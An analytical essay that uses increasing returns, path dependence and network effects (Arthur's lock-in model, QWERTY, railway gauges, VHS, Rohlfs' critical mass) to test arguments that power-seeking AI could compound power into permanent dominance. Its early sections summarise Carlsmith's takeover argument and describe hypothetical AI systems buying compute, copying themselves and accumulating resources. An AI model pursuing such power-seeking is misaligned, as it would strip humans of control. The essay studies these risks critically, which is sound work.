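# Increasing returns, path dependence and winner-take-all markets as precedents for AI power

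## The argument and the measures of dominance

Economists speak of increasing returns when each further unit made, sold or adopted makes the next one cheaper or more valuable. Textbook markets mostly have diminishing returns. The Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, a page on the work of the economist W. Brian Arthur, gives the example of Norway, which has only so many good sites for hydroelectric dams. Once the best sites are gone, each further dam costs more, and oil keeps a place in the market. Where returns increase, a company or technology that gets ahead gains a further advantage from its lead and can take most of the market without being the best. Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that such a market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start". Sociologists have studied a related pattern in careers and reputations, which they call cumulative advantage.

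Some arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) rest on a similar feedback, with power in place of sales. An AI system with some money, computers or influence could use them to acquire more, and an early lead could become permanent. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the end point a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other respects that would enable its holder "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025).

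### From power to more power

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets out the worry at length and with care. Its argument has six steps, all of which would occur by 2070. First, people become able to build AI systems that plan, understand their strategic situation and outdo the best humans at tasks that confer power. Second, they have strong incentives to build them. Third, it is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use. Fourth, some systems in use seek power in damaging ways. Fifth, this power-seeking scales up until humanity has permanently lost control. Sixth, that loss is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability of all six at about 5 per cent in 2021 and above 10 per cent a year later. Feedback matters most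 to the fifth step, where scattered misbehaviour has to grow into a loss of control that humanity cannot reverse.

Much of Carlsmith's case concerns why such a system might seek power. He defines power, roughly, as whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives. An agent with almost any goal does better with more options, so a system that plans well, and whose designers got its goals wrong, would usually have a reason to seek power whatever those goals were. He calls this claim instrumental convergence. He cites a rudimentary case in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to take control of the movable blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock a ramp away before the seekers could reach it. The environment was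 very simple and the trainers were not trying to discourage this behaviour, so the result shows that the incentive exists but shows little about how hard it would be to train away.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses formal decision theory to examine the claim that they will. It finds some truth in the claim but questions its value for prediction, because we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

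The feedback argument requires that an agent both want power and be able to compound it. The two are connected, because how easily an agent can gain power affects whether it acts on the desire. Carlsmith observes that few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the returns to the effort are too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If each gain in power makes the next one easier, even a weak desire for power could come to determine what a well-placed agent does.

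Carlsmith lists ways an AI system might gain power, and several of them lead into one another, so gains could compound. A system could use money to buy or rent computing capacity, use that capacity to run more copies of itself or train new systems, and have the copies sell services to bring in more money. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a later restatement by a careers-advice organisation, describes a scenario in which hundreds of millions of copies of a roughly human-level system earn money, do research and expand their own numbers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI that companies use internally, describes a similar accumulation within a single developer. These are hypothetical scenarios, and Carlsmith warns that the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it is "non-trivial".

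In the economic model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an AI uses resources to build the power to appropriate, and each level of power lets it take everything that weaker agents hold. It must therefore take from the weak before it has enough resources to build the power to take from the strong. The process can start because taking from the very weakest is assumed to require no resources. Without that assumption, an AI that began with no resources could not take the first step.

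Stated in full, the feedback argument has four premises:

1. Holding power makes gaining more power easier.
2. The feedback is strong enough to raise the holder's share, and not only the amount it holds.
3. The dominance that results lasts.
4. An AI system could enter such a loop and keep what it gains.

Each of these can fail even when the ones before it hold. A saver earns interest on a growing balance, so money helps the saver gain more money, but everybody else's savings grow too, and the saver's share of the total may never change. The share matters because power usually meets resistance. Carlsmith points out that the success of an attempt to seize power depends on the strength of the opposition as well as the ability of whoever makes the attempt. And a firm can win a whole market and lose it ten years later.

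Markets offer direct evidence on the first three premises if "power" means a position in a market. Economists can measure whether past sales bring further sales, whether the leader's share rises as a result, and how many years the lead lasts. If "power" means the ability to command or to force, these measurements provide only an analogy, because firms compete under laws that somebody else enforces. Market history also provides only an analogy for the premise about AI systems, because the firms in it have human owners and staff. Even the current rivalry between AI developers is evidence about companies that own AI systems, rather than about a system that holds power itself. The same limit applies to reassuring evidence too. If dominant firms often fall, that reassures us about AI only to the extent that the causes of their fall would also affect an AI system.

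### When feedback raises a share

Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantage, posed a useful puzzle. Someone with money can invest it to get more money. Why, then, do people expect steady growth from investments but think an abrupt explosion of intelligence plausible? Both involve positive feedback, a loop in which having more of something raises the rate at which more arrives. Part of the answer lies in how steeply the rate rises with size, and a single equation captures it:

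dY/dt = kY^p

In the equation dY/dt = kY^p, Y is the amount a party holds, dY/dt is its growth rate, k is a constant that sets the pace, and p is the growth exponent. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate in proportion to size, kY^(p−1). If p is below 1, this proportional rate falls as a party gets bigger, so the smaller party catches up. If p equals 1, the proportional rate doesn't depend on size. If p is above 1, the bigger party grows proportionally faster and pulls away.

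Suppose two parties start at 2 and 1, with the same p and k = 1. The larger party starts with 67 per cent of the total.

| Growth exponent | Time elapsed | Larger party | Smaller party | Ratio | Larger party's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 41.1 | 36.0 | 1.14 | 53% |
| 1 | 10 | 44,053 | 22,026 | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 98% |

With an exponent of 0.5, the ratio falls towards 1 even though there is still feedback. Each party grows faster the more it has, and the absolute gap between them widens from 1 to about 5. A leader in this position could report bigger gains every year while losing its relative advantage.

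An exponent of 1 gives ordinary exponential growth, and the ratio stays at 2. In Forethought's example, if the United States produces eight times as much as the United Kingdom and both economies grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio stays at 8.

With an exponent of 2 the ratio grows without limit. The equation sends the larger party to infinity at time 0.5, when the smaller has only reached 2. Nothing real becomes infinite, so some constraint must bind before that moment, and the leader's final share depends on when it does. (Growth of this kind is called hyperbolic, and some models of economies after advanced AI assume it.)

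An exponent above 1 does not by itself produce dominance within any period that matters. With an exponent of 1.05 and the same starting points, the ratio rises only from 2 to about 2.05 while the larger party doubles from 2 to 4. The rival would have to grow about twelve-billion-fold before the leader was ten times its size. With an exponent of 2, the rival would have to grow by only 80 per cent. Evidence that feedback exists, or even that it slightly favours the leader, therefore leaves most of the argument's second premise unproved, and the size of the exponent has to be measured.

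The same exponent need not hold at every size. In the discussion under Grace's question, a commenter, Larks, noted that fixed costs keep very small sums of money almost entirely out of the financial markets, while people with higher incomes consume more, which slows the growth of their wealth. On this account, the growth rate of wealth rises with size at the bottom of the scale and falls with size further up. Carlsmith mentions constraints that might affect an AI system in a similar way, since improving its capabilities could take computing resources, data and slow trial and error in the physical world.

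The equation also leaves out interaction between the parties. Each grows from its own holdings at the same pace k, and neither trades with, copies or robs the other. Copying can give a follower a faster pace than the leader's, which may offset the advantage that an exponent above 1 gives the leader.

### Five things called dominance

The growth exponent describes shares, but people who call a firm dominant often mean its rank, profit, survival or power to coerce. Market share is one firm's fraction of all sales in a market. Rank is the firm's place in the order, regardless of how far it is from the next firm. Profit is revenue minus costs. Survival means only that the firm still exists. The Santa Fe Institute contrasts Google with Yahoo, a rival that did not win, but Yahoo still runs a well-known website. Coercion is the ability to make others comply by force or the threat of it.

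A firm might sell 60 of the 100 units in a young market, at a profit of $10 each. If the market grows to 300 units some years later and the firm sells 90 of them at a profit of $8 each, its share halves from 60 to 30 per cent, but its profit rises from $600 to $720. It still ranks first if no rival sells more than 60 units. Counting the firm's years in first place would then suggest lasting dominance, while measuring its market share would show a steep decline.

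Coercion differs most from the other measures of dominance, and a decisive strategic advantage requires it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the discussion of Bostrom's chapter that an economically dominant firm is much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. He added that a team with a budget of a billion dollars that became a thousand times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and that a ten-thousand-fold gain would leave it with a modest fraction of world output. Christiano was answering another participant, diegocaleiro, who had suggested that a project need not outproduce the world if it can control the right small part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. That may be so, but the market analogy would not cover such a case, because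 firms do not gain control of armies by selling more.

Forethought takes a different view of the link between wealth and domination, though it writes about countries. It argues that a country that came to produce more than 99 per cent of world output could obtain a decisive strategic advantage without any aggression, assuming other countries did not intervene by force before the gap opened. This differs from Christiano's case partly because a state can seize a firm's property, while no such authority exists above a powerful country. An AI system would start out in a weaker position than the firm, at least legally, because it would itself be property.

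A decisive strategic advantage also depends on the time and the rivals. Technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now, as the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes. Domination may also require much more than the capacity to destroy, since the dominant party might have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. Participants in Grace's discussion disagreed even about the clearest modern candidate, the American monopoly on atomic bombs in 1945. One thought the United States could have used it to dominate the world. Another answered that the Soviet Union had recently recovered from losing a large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing, and would have survived the loss of a few cities. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, any small group within the country would have found it hard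 to do so.

Carlsmith's own concern is that humans could lose control of their future even if no single party reaches this position, for example if many AI systems of similar strength compete and none can dominate the rest. He compares this to the situation of chimpanzees, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single person or institution rules it.

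## Increasing returns, path dependence and lock-in

The growth equation starts with one party already ahead, but Marshall could not work out which firm would get the good start. Full knowledge of the firms' costs and the customers' wishes would not have been enough to predict it. In the 1980s, economists returned to the problem and asked how accidents determine the winner and whether anyone can undo the result later.

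### Where increasing returns come from

The simplest source of increasing returns is a fixed cost, which a producer pays once however much it sells. If a program costs $1 million to write and almost nothing to copy, the average cost per copy is about $1,000 with a thousand customers and $1 with a million. Similarly, a busy railway line carries each ton more cheaply than a quiet one. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, cites strong evidence of this in American rail freight from 1870 onward.

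Producers also improve with practice, which economists call learning by doing. A product gets cheaper or better as the total number ever made goes up. Experience in using the product can have the same effect. Supersonic aircraft, for example, improved rapidly once engineers had seen real ones fly. A firm that benefits from spreading a fixed cost over its current customers loses that advantage if they leave, but it keeps what it has learned from past production through a bad year, although rivals may copy it.

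The third source is adoption. A telephone or a track gauge is worth more to each user when more people use it, which economists call a network effect.

### Arthur's model

Arthur addressed Marshall's problem by putting the accidents into the model. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Customers arrive one at a time as their old equipment wears out. Each picks whichever technology gives the higher return at that moment and keeps it. Half the customers, whom Arthur calls R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, S, naturally prefer B. An outside observer knows everything about this market except the order in which customers will arrive.

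Each customer's payoff is a fixed preference plus r times the number of people who have already adopted the technology. Suppose that customers value their preferred technology at 3 more than the other and that r is 1. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of past adopters, the payoffs are:

| Customer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R | 3 + n_A | n_B |
| S | n_A | 3 + n_B |

At first R customers choose A and S customers choose B. An S customer switches to A only when n_A is greater than n_B + 3, so A must be at least 4 adoptions ahead. (At a lead of exactly 3 the payoffs tie, and we assume that customers then follow their own preference.) Once A is 4 ahead, every customer chooses A and adds to its lead, so B never gets another adopter and the market is locked in to A. B locks in the same way if it gets 4 ahead.

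Before lock-in, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technical note, treats the lead as a random walk between two absorbing barriers, like the money of a gambler who bets on coin tosses until he is ruined or has won everything. If the barriers are at +4 and −4 and A's current lead is x, A wins with probability (x + 4)/8, and lock-in takes (4 − x)(4 + x) more adoptions on average.

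| A's current lead | Chance that A wins | Average further adoptions before lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 |
| 1 | 62.5% | 15 |
| 2 | 75% | 12 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 7 |
| 4 | 100% | 0 |

So if the two technologies start level, lock-in takes 16 adoptions on average. If it happens on the sixteenth, ten customers have chosen one technology and six the other, and every later customer chooses the technology with ten.

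A lead of 3 doesn't make A more likely to win the next customer, because S customers still choose B. It improves A's chances of taking the whole market only by bringing A closer to the barrier. The feedback changes no one's choice until the lead passes 3, after which every customer chooses A. In the growth equation, by contrast, greater size always brings faster growth.

The same eight customers, four of each type, can produce different outcomes depending on the order in which they arrive. If the four R customers come first, A gains a lead of four and the S customers choose it too. If the four S customers come first, all eight choose B. If the types alternate, the market splits evenly. Economists call a process path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events.

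How soon lock-in comes depends on how strong the feedback is compared with people's preferences. In a survey of path dependence, Douglas Puffert of the University of Warwick gives a version in which customers value their preferred technology at 2 more than the other, and every ten adoptions add 1 to a technology's payoff. One technology must then lead by more than 20 adoptions before customers who prefer the other will choose it, which takes 441 adoptions on average (21 squared), by the same arithmetic as before. Unequal preferences make one technology more likely to win. If R customers prefer A by 3, S customers prefer B by only 1, and each adoption adds 1, A needs a lead of 2 to lock in while B needs a lead of 4, and A wins two times in three from a level start.

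### Four properties, and when they disappear

Arthur found that choice under increasing returns typically has four properties.

The first is potential inefficiency. In Arthur's 1989 example, all customers have the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter, and its value rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. Technology B is worth only 4 to its first adopter, but its value rises by 3 with every ten. The two would be equally valuable after thirty adoptions each, and B would be better beyond that. But the first customer picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and B never reaches thirty adoptions.

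The second is inflexibility, meaning that a small tax or subsidy will not reverse the outcome. In the first example, a subsidy of just over 1 would win S customers back to B when A leads by 4, but it would have to exceed 97 once A leads by 100. Governments that try to keep two such technologies in balance are on what Arthur calls a "razor-edge", because a small subsidy has no effect and a large one may drive out the technology that was winning.

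The third property is unpredictability. An observer can be sure that one technology will take the market but can only estimate each one's chances. Arthur calls the last property non-ergodicity, meaning that small early events do not average out as the market grows. The same market could therefore end up with a different winner if only its first few customers had been different.

These properties depend on returns that keep increasing. If r is 0, returns are constant and customers follow their own tastes. The gap between the technologies varies randomly and grows much more slowly than the market. After 10,000 adoptions a typical gap is about 100, and each technology will usually have between 49 and 51 per cent of the market. The outcome is efficient and predictable, and the effect of early accidents fades, though a small subsidy still has no effect because nobody is close to changing their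 choice. If r is −1, returns diminish. When a technology gets 4 adoptions ahead, even its natural supporters choose the other one, and the lead shrinks. The market settles near an even split, and none of the four properties appears.

Returns may also increase for a time and then level off, for example when a technology's makers have nothing left to learn about it. Arthur points out that the market can then be shared. Suppose past adoptions can add at most 2 to a technology's payoff. No lead can then outweigh a preference worth 3, so lock-in never happens. If the limit is 10, lock-in is possible only early on. A has to get 4 adopters ahead before B has its seventh. To predict permanent dominance from a learning advantage, one therefore needs to know where the learning stops as well as how fast it is now.

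Differences among customers can also keep one technology from taking the whole market. Two machines for spinning cotton, the ring and the mule, shared the market until the 1920s. The ring was more efficient but needed a narrow range of cotton grades, so mills with access to different cotton kept choosing different machines.

### The case of QWERTY

The best-known test of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. In 1873 Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in the QWERTY order to stop the typebars of his early machine from jamming. The layout stayed in use even though that design was soon abandoned. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, explained why in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because they could hire people trained on them, and learners chose QWERTY because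 offices had the machines. In David's account, the same feedback later shut out a better layout that August Dvorak invented in 1932. David repeated a claim that typists who switched would recover the cost of retraining within ten days.

Much of the support for Dvorak's layout came from a test by the US Navy, which reported a rise in production of about 74 per cent, according to the Library of Congress (2023). Dvorak was the Navy's efficiency expert at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reexamined the typing trials and found little reliable evidence. The Navy had compared two groups of typists who were not alike to begin with. It measured the Dvorak group's progress by comparing speed on the first day with speed on the last, but for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four days with the average of the last four. Averaging raises the starting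 figure for typists who are improving and lowers the final one, so the method understated QWERTY's gains.

The General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government, came to the opposite conclusion after a later four-month test in 1956 and decided to keep QWERTY. The New York Times reported that typists on the new keyboard were less accurate and gained less speed, according to *Consider, from the post-WWII New York Times* (2014), a blog post that quotes the coverage.

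Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. The ergonomic studies they cited found an advantage for Dvorak of 2 to 6 per cent at most. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics whom Puffert consulted, estimates that QWERTY is about 10 per cent slower than Dvorak. For someone who types 60 words a minute on QWERTY, these estimates amount to a gain of roughly one to seven words a minute. Even the largest gain is far below the Navy's result, and it doesn't make it likely that an office would profit from retraining its staff.

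Liebowitz and Margolis disputed a popular story that QWERTY first won because of a single typing contest, showing that typists on other keyboards won contests too. But as Puffert points out, David had never given the contest so much weight. Liebowitz and Margolis did not answer his actual argument, which was about typing schools. They suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts themselves, but did not show that any did so in the years when QWERTY became dominant. They also argued that manufacturers must have adopted QWERTY because it helped them compete. That is plausible, but a layout would help manufacturers compete if most trained typists already knew it, whatever its ergonomic merits.

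*Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013) gives the sceptics some further support. It examines the French, German and other variants of the layout and finds that each was an efficient adaptation to local needs. If that is right, the keyboard was less of an accident than David supposed, and countries could adjust the layout despite lock-in, so long as they kept most of it.

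### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis thought economists were using weak claims about path dependence to lend credibility to a strong one. Their *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) separates three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out worse than some alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. In the third, people knew of a better outcome and could have reached it, but did not.

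They illustrate the degrees with the rivalry between two videocassette formats, Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS, which VHS won. If the formats were equally good and VHS won by luck, the path dependence is first-degree. It is second-degree if Betamax later proved better in ways that early buyers could not have foreseen, and third-degree if most buyers preferred Betamax all along but each bought VHS because they did not know that the others agreed.

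They argue that only the third degree would show that markets make avoidable mistakes, and that it should be rare because a known mistake is an opportunity for profit. Arthur's 1989 example shows how this might work. The first customer gets 10 from A and 4 from B. If somebody owned B and knew how good it would become, they could pay the first customer a little over 6 to choose it. The second customer would need slightly less, since B improves with each adoption, and after twenty customers B would be worth 10 without a subsidy. If B's payoff rises evenly, the subsidies total about 63, which the owner could recover later by charging more. A customer who could see the whole table might also wait, since later adopters always do better than earlier ones. Arthur excluded these responses by assuming that customers cannot put off their choice, that they ignore future adoptions, and that nobody owns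 either technology.

Puffert accepts that foresight and ownership can prevent some bad outcomes, but he thinks that most cases in the literature involve people who could not foresee the outcome. An investor can't profit from a technology's future superiority before anyone knows about it. Rational expectations about what later customers will choose can even make lock-in worse, as Arthur (1989) found in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. People who expect a technology to win have a reason to adopt it now, even if they have little basis for that expectation.

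VHS beat Betamax even though Betamax had the early advantage. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. When RCA brought VHS to the United States in the summer of 1977, its machine could record for four hours and Sony's for two. VHS was outselling Betamax within months. Liebowitz and Margolis found little difference in quality between the formats apart from cassette size. JVC had chosen a larger cassette for VHS, which held more tape and allowed longer recordings. Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that VHS won because it suited customers better.

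But increasing returns probably mattered later on. Puffert draws on work by Michael Cusumano and colleagues (1992), who found that manufacturers and distributors moved to VHS partly because they saw others doing so and expected it to become the standard. Video rental shops then stocked more films for the format that more people owned, which helps explain why Sony eventually withdrew Betamax. The rental market came too late to explain how VHS got ahead. VHS had overcome Betamax's early sales lead by offering a feature that buyers wanted.

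### David's reply and the rejoinder

David did not concede, and in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999) he objects first to the burden of proof. Deirdre McCloskey, another economic historian, had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David calls this kind of test circular because it judges the whole history by whether a switch would be profitable for one firm today, given everything that has already happened. Where network effects or learning are present, economic theory gives no reason to presume that the market picked the best option, so in his view anyone who believes that it did should have to show it.

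He also sets out what anyone arguing for path dependence has to show. First, several paths must have been feasible, each stable enough that people who took it would not soon drift back to a single common outcome. Second, the choice among them must have come either from interactions that nobody intended as a collective decision, or from a decision-maker who gave little weight to the consequences that interest us now. Both conditions can hold without the result being bad. To show that the market went wrong, one must also show that the positive feedback prevented prices from guiding people to the better path.

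David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, argues that the three degrees of path dependence classify outcomes by their efficiency, whereas path dependence is a property of the process that leads to them. He adds that it can matter who wins even if society as a whole loses nothing, because the owners and employees of the losing firms do lose. By lock-in he means only that a system has entered a stable state that it can't leave without an outside shock. In the 1950s, for example, microwave transmission undermined the regulatory regime of American telephony, and the break-up of AT&T eventually followed. David says that keyboards and railway gauges are useful illustrations rather than typical cases, because shocks disrupt most locked-in arrangements more often.

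In *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement*, Liebowitz and Margolis (2013) accuse David and other defenders of lock-in of retreating. They say these defenders now hold that the theory needs no empirical support, that market failure was never an important part of it, and that nobody should have taken the evidence literally, but still claim that the theory matters for policy. The charge has some force, because David's 1985 article said that competition had driven the industry into standardising on "the *wrong* system", and the ten-day figure was a factual claim that has not held up. Puffert replies that the remark was a minor part of the argument. That seems a fair reading of David's aims, but it isn't evidence that the remark was true.

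On the evidence so far, Liebowitz and Margolis have shown that QWERTY is not a costly mistake that typists could profitably correct. David has shown how it could have become the standard without being the best layout, and Liebowitz and Margolis have not refuted that mechanism. Neither side has shown what share of early typists learned at independent schools and what share learned from manufacturers. Those figures would do much to settle whether the outcome depended on chance.

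The dispute over efficiency matters little to the feedback argument about power. That argument depends on a lead lasting, and a lead can last whether or not the leader is better than its rivals. David's concession that most lock-ins face frequent disruption is a bigger problem for the argument than any result from the typing trials.

### Railway gauges

The history of railway track is better evidence for path dependence. More than half of the world's railway routes use a gauge (the distance between the rails) of 4 feet 8.5 inches. Puffert traces this gauge to the engineer George Stephenson, who had worked on a horse-drawn coal tramway near Newcastle. Stephenson kept the gauge he knew when he built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for early railways elsewhere. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. If they had won it, or if Stephenson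 had learned his trade at almost any other mine, the world's most common gauge would probably be different.

The choice of railway gauge meets both of David's conditions. Several gauges were workable, and the man who made the crucial choice was not thinking about international freight in later centuries. The case also avoids the main weakness of the QWERTY example, because there is direct evidence that engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge. Later companies nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their own engineers disagreed.

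The gauge survives because track and rolling stock must fit each other. Replacement wagons must fit the existing track, replacement track must fit the existing wagons, and a railway almost never replaces both at once. A railway also has little reason to change its gauge while its neighbours keep theirs. Durable equipment cannot by itself explain the gauge's survival, because none of the original track or rolling stock remains.

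However, the feedback worked only between connecting lines, and it did not produce one world standard. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s. Once demand for long-distance traffic grew, railway companies merged or cooperated and soon settled on a common gauge, the kind of profitable correction Liebowitz and Margolis would expect. Standardizing was harder elsewhere. Britain's Great Western Railway kept its own gauge until 1892, and Australia and Argentina each still have three. Spain's separate gauge became more of a nuisance as its economy joined the rest of Europe's, but the estimated $5 billion cost of conversion deterred the country from changing it. Every region that did adopt a single gauge adopted one of the earliest.

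Puffert attributes most of the resulting waste to limited foresight rather than market failure. Builders of short local lines could not have known that their tracks would one day form part of a continental network. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, this is second-degree path dependence, which they regard as commonplace. It is still important, because it has affected a major industry for nearly two centuries.

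British coal wagons come closer to third-degree path dependence. Collieries owned many of the small wagons on British railways, and regulations required the railways either to carry even antiquated ones at set rates or to pay heavy compensation. Peter Scott, whose work Puffert describes, estimated that replacing the wagons and related equipment with larger, railway-owned ones would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned society a return of about 24 per cent. The railways would have received too little of that return to make the change pay, and they would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. An earlier study by Van Vleck had defended the small wagons as convenient for small deliveries, but Scott found that few coal users benefited from those. The wagons lasted until the government nationalised both the railways and the mines after the Second World War,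 and the problem soon disappeared once both had the same owner.

### Standards and their owners

No company controlled QWERTY. Remington made the first machines that used it, but other manufacturers adopted the layout with slight changes, and a typist who knew QWERTY could work on any of them. Time's *Digraphic Typewriter* reported that Remington, Royal and Underwood had all built machines with Dvorak's layout but hesitated to put them on general sale, because millions of typists had trained on QWERTY. The standard constrained all three companies and gave none of them power over the others. Similarly, Stephenson's railway gauge spread around the world without giving him control of the railways that used it.

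Arthur's model assumes that both technologies are open to everyone, and he notes that patents and trade secrets would break this assumption. In the model, technology A can take the entire market while a hundred firms compete to sell it. Lock-in keeps one firm in power only if that firm can also stop others from supplying A or anything compatible with it. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* extends lock-in to companies, citing Facebook's victory over Myspace, but the extension depends on this further condition.

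VHS falls in between. JVC developed the format but shared it with several large competitors. This helped VHS beat Betamax, which Sony had launched without major partners, but it also meant that JVC had to split the sales with its rivals. The owner Liebowitz and Margolis imagine, who subsidises early adopters of a better technology and raises the price later, would be in a stronger position than JVC. Ownership makes a market less likely to settle on the worse technology, but it also gives the owner a locked-in market to exploit.

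Lock-in to a firm also ends differently from lock-in to a shared standard. A firm can go bankrupt, lose its patents or be broken up by a court, and its customers may keep using the same technology afterwards. A shared standard has no owner that can fail or be broken up, so replacing it means persuading large numbers of people to switch together. QWERTY has lasted for about 150 years partly for that reason, but its survival is not evidence that a typewriter company could have stayed dominant for nearly as long.

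## Network effects and winner-take-all markets

A single company can own a telephone network, unlike QWERTY or the standard railway gauge. If it refuses to connect its network to those of its rivals, its customers can call only one another, so each new customer makes its service more valuable without adding value to its rivals' services.

### Direct and indirect effects

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) distinguishes two main kinds of network effect. The telephone has a direct effect, because each new subscriber is another person to call. The effect is indirect for a personal computer, whose owners benefit because software firms write more programs for a machine that more people own. Repair services can work in the same way. Foreign car makers at first sold fewer cars because buyers knew that the makers' service networks were thin and inexperienced.

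Whether a firm benefits from its own size depends on whether its products are compatible with those of other firms. Any stereo record player could play any stereo record, so the number of players a brand sold did not affect the supply of records for them. Quadraphonic discs worked only on players that used the same technology, so the owners of each type of player formed a separate network.

### Critical mass

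Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Laboratories, asked in 1974 how a company could launch a service that is useless until other people have it. His main example was video calling. *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook* (Schmalensee, 2011) reprints his paper and sets out a simple version of its model.

Give each person a type t between 0 and 1, with equal numbers of people at every level, and let n be the share of the population that has joined. The service is worth t × n to that person, who joins if tn is at least the price p. (This p is a price and has nothing to do with the growth exponent.) When a share n has joined, everybody whose type is at least p/n wants to belong, which is a share 1 − p/n of the population. The network stops changing when the share that wants to belong equals the share that already does:

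1 − p/n = n, or n(1 − n) = p

At a price of 0.16, this equation has two solutions, 0.2 and 0.8. An empty network also stays empty, since nobody will pay to join when there is no one to call. The table shows two networks at this price, assuming everyone reconsiders once per round.

| Round | Network that starts at 19% | Network that starts at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 36% |
| 2 | 0% | 56% |
| 3 | 0% | 71% |
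| 4 | 0% | 78% |
| 5 | 0% | 79% |

Everybody leaves the first network within two rounds, while the second grows towards 80 per cent. The tipping point between them, 20 per cent, is the critical mass. A network that starts with the whole population shrinks to 80 per cent, because the people with the lowest types will not pay 0.16 even to reach everyone.

A lower price makes it easier for a network to get started. At a price of 0.09, the critical mass is 10 per cent of the population, and a network that passes it grows to 90 per cent. Above 0.25, the only stable outcome is an empty network, even though three-quarters of the population would pay more than 0.25 if everybody else belonged. The collapse may not be obvious at first. At a price of 0.26, a network that begins with everyone takes seven rounds to lose half its members and seven more to lose the rest.

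Rohlfs considered two ways to reach critical mass: giving the service away to a selected group for a limited time, and charging a low price that rises as people join. He warned that with free service "half measures are worse than useless", because a network that stops short of critical mass shrinks back to nothing. He also noted that most people care about reaching particular groups, and that each group can have its own critical mass. In a country of a million people, a service priced at 0.16 needs 200,000 subscribers before it grows unaided. At a college of 5,000 whose students want to reach only one another, and value doing so just as highly, the same service needs 1,000. Rohlfs thought that the smallest groups, pairs of people who wanted to talk to each other, probably explained much of the telephone's early success.

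A network needs a critical mass of users to survive, but a network that reaches it won't necessarily drive out its rivals, since two networks could each be large enough to keep going.

### When a market tips

Economists say that a market tips when one firm's lead grows until it has nearly all the customers. Suppose 600 people in a town of 1,000 use messaging service A and the other 400 use B, and each person a user can reach is worth one cent a month. Access to A's members is worth $6 a month and access to B's is worth $4. A new resident with no other preference picks A, which makes A more attractive to the next. For A to take the whole town, the network effect must be strong across the whole market, using both services must be expensive or inconvenient, users must care little about the differences between the services, and people on one service must be unable to message people on the other.

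If A and B connect, either one gives access to all 1,000 people, so A's lead gives it no advantage. Katz and Shapiro found that when all products are compatible, firms with the same costs end up with equal shares and sell more in total than they would if their products were incompatible. Compatibility can leave a leading firm worse off, and firms with large networks tend to resist it even where it would benefit society. A common standard needs the leader's consent, but a rival may be able to build an adapter without it. In the 1960s, for example, Honeywell wrote a program that let its mainframe computers run software made for IBM's.

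Multihoming, which means using several competing products at once, also weakens a lead. Suppose a user would pay $1 a month to avoid the trouble of running a second service. A's members will still add B to reach its 400 people, and B's members will add A to reach its 600. A new service can then recruit people who stay on the old one. If avoiding the trouble is worth $5, B's members still add A, because that access is worth $6 to them, but A's members don't add B, because that access is worth only $4. A soon reaches the entire town, and B's members have no reason to keep B. So multihoming protects rivals only when the leader's own users find it worth the trouble.

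Demand for variety can also keep B in business. If each extra member is worth one cent to a user, someone who would pay $3 extra for B's design will stay until A is more than 300 members ahead. Network effects may also be local. A nurse whose colleagues all use B gains little from 600 strangers on A. If most people are in her position, each workplace or family settles on its own service, much as separate regions settled on separate railway gauges.

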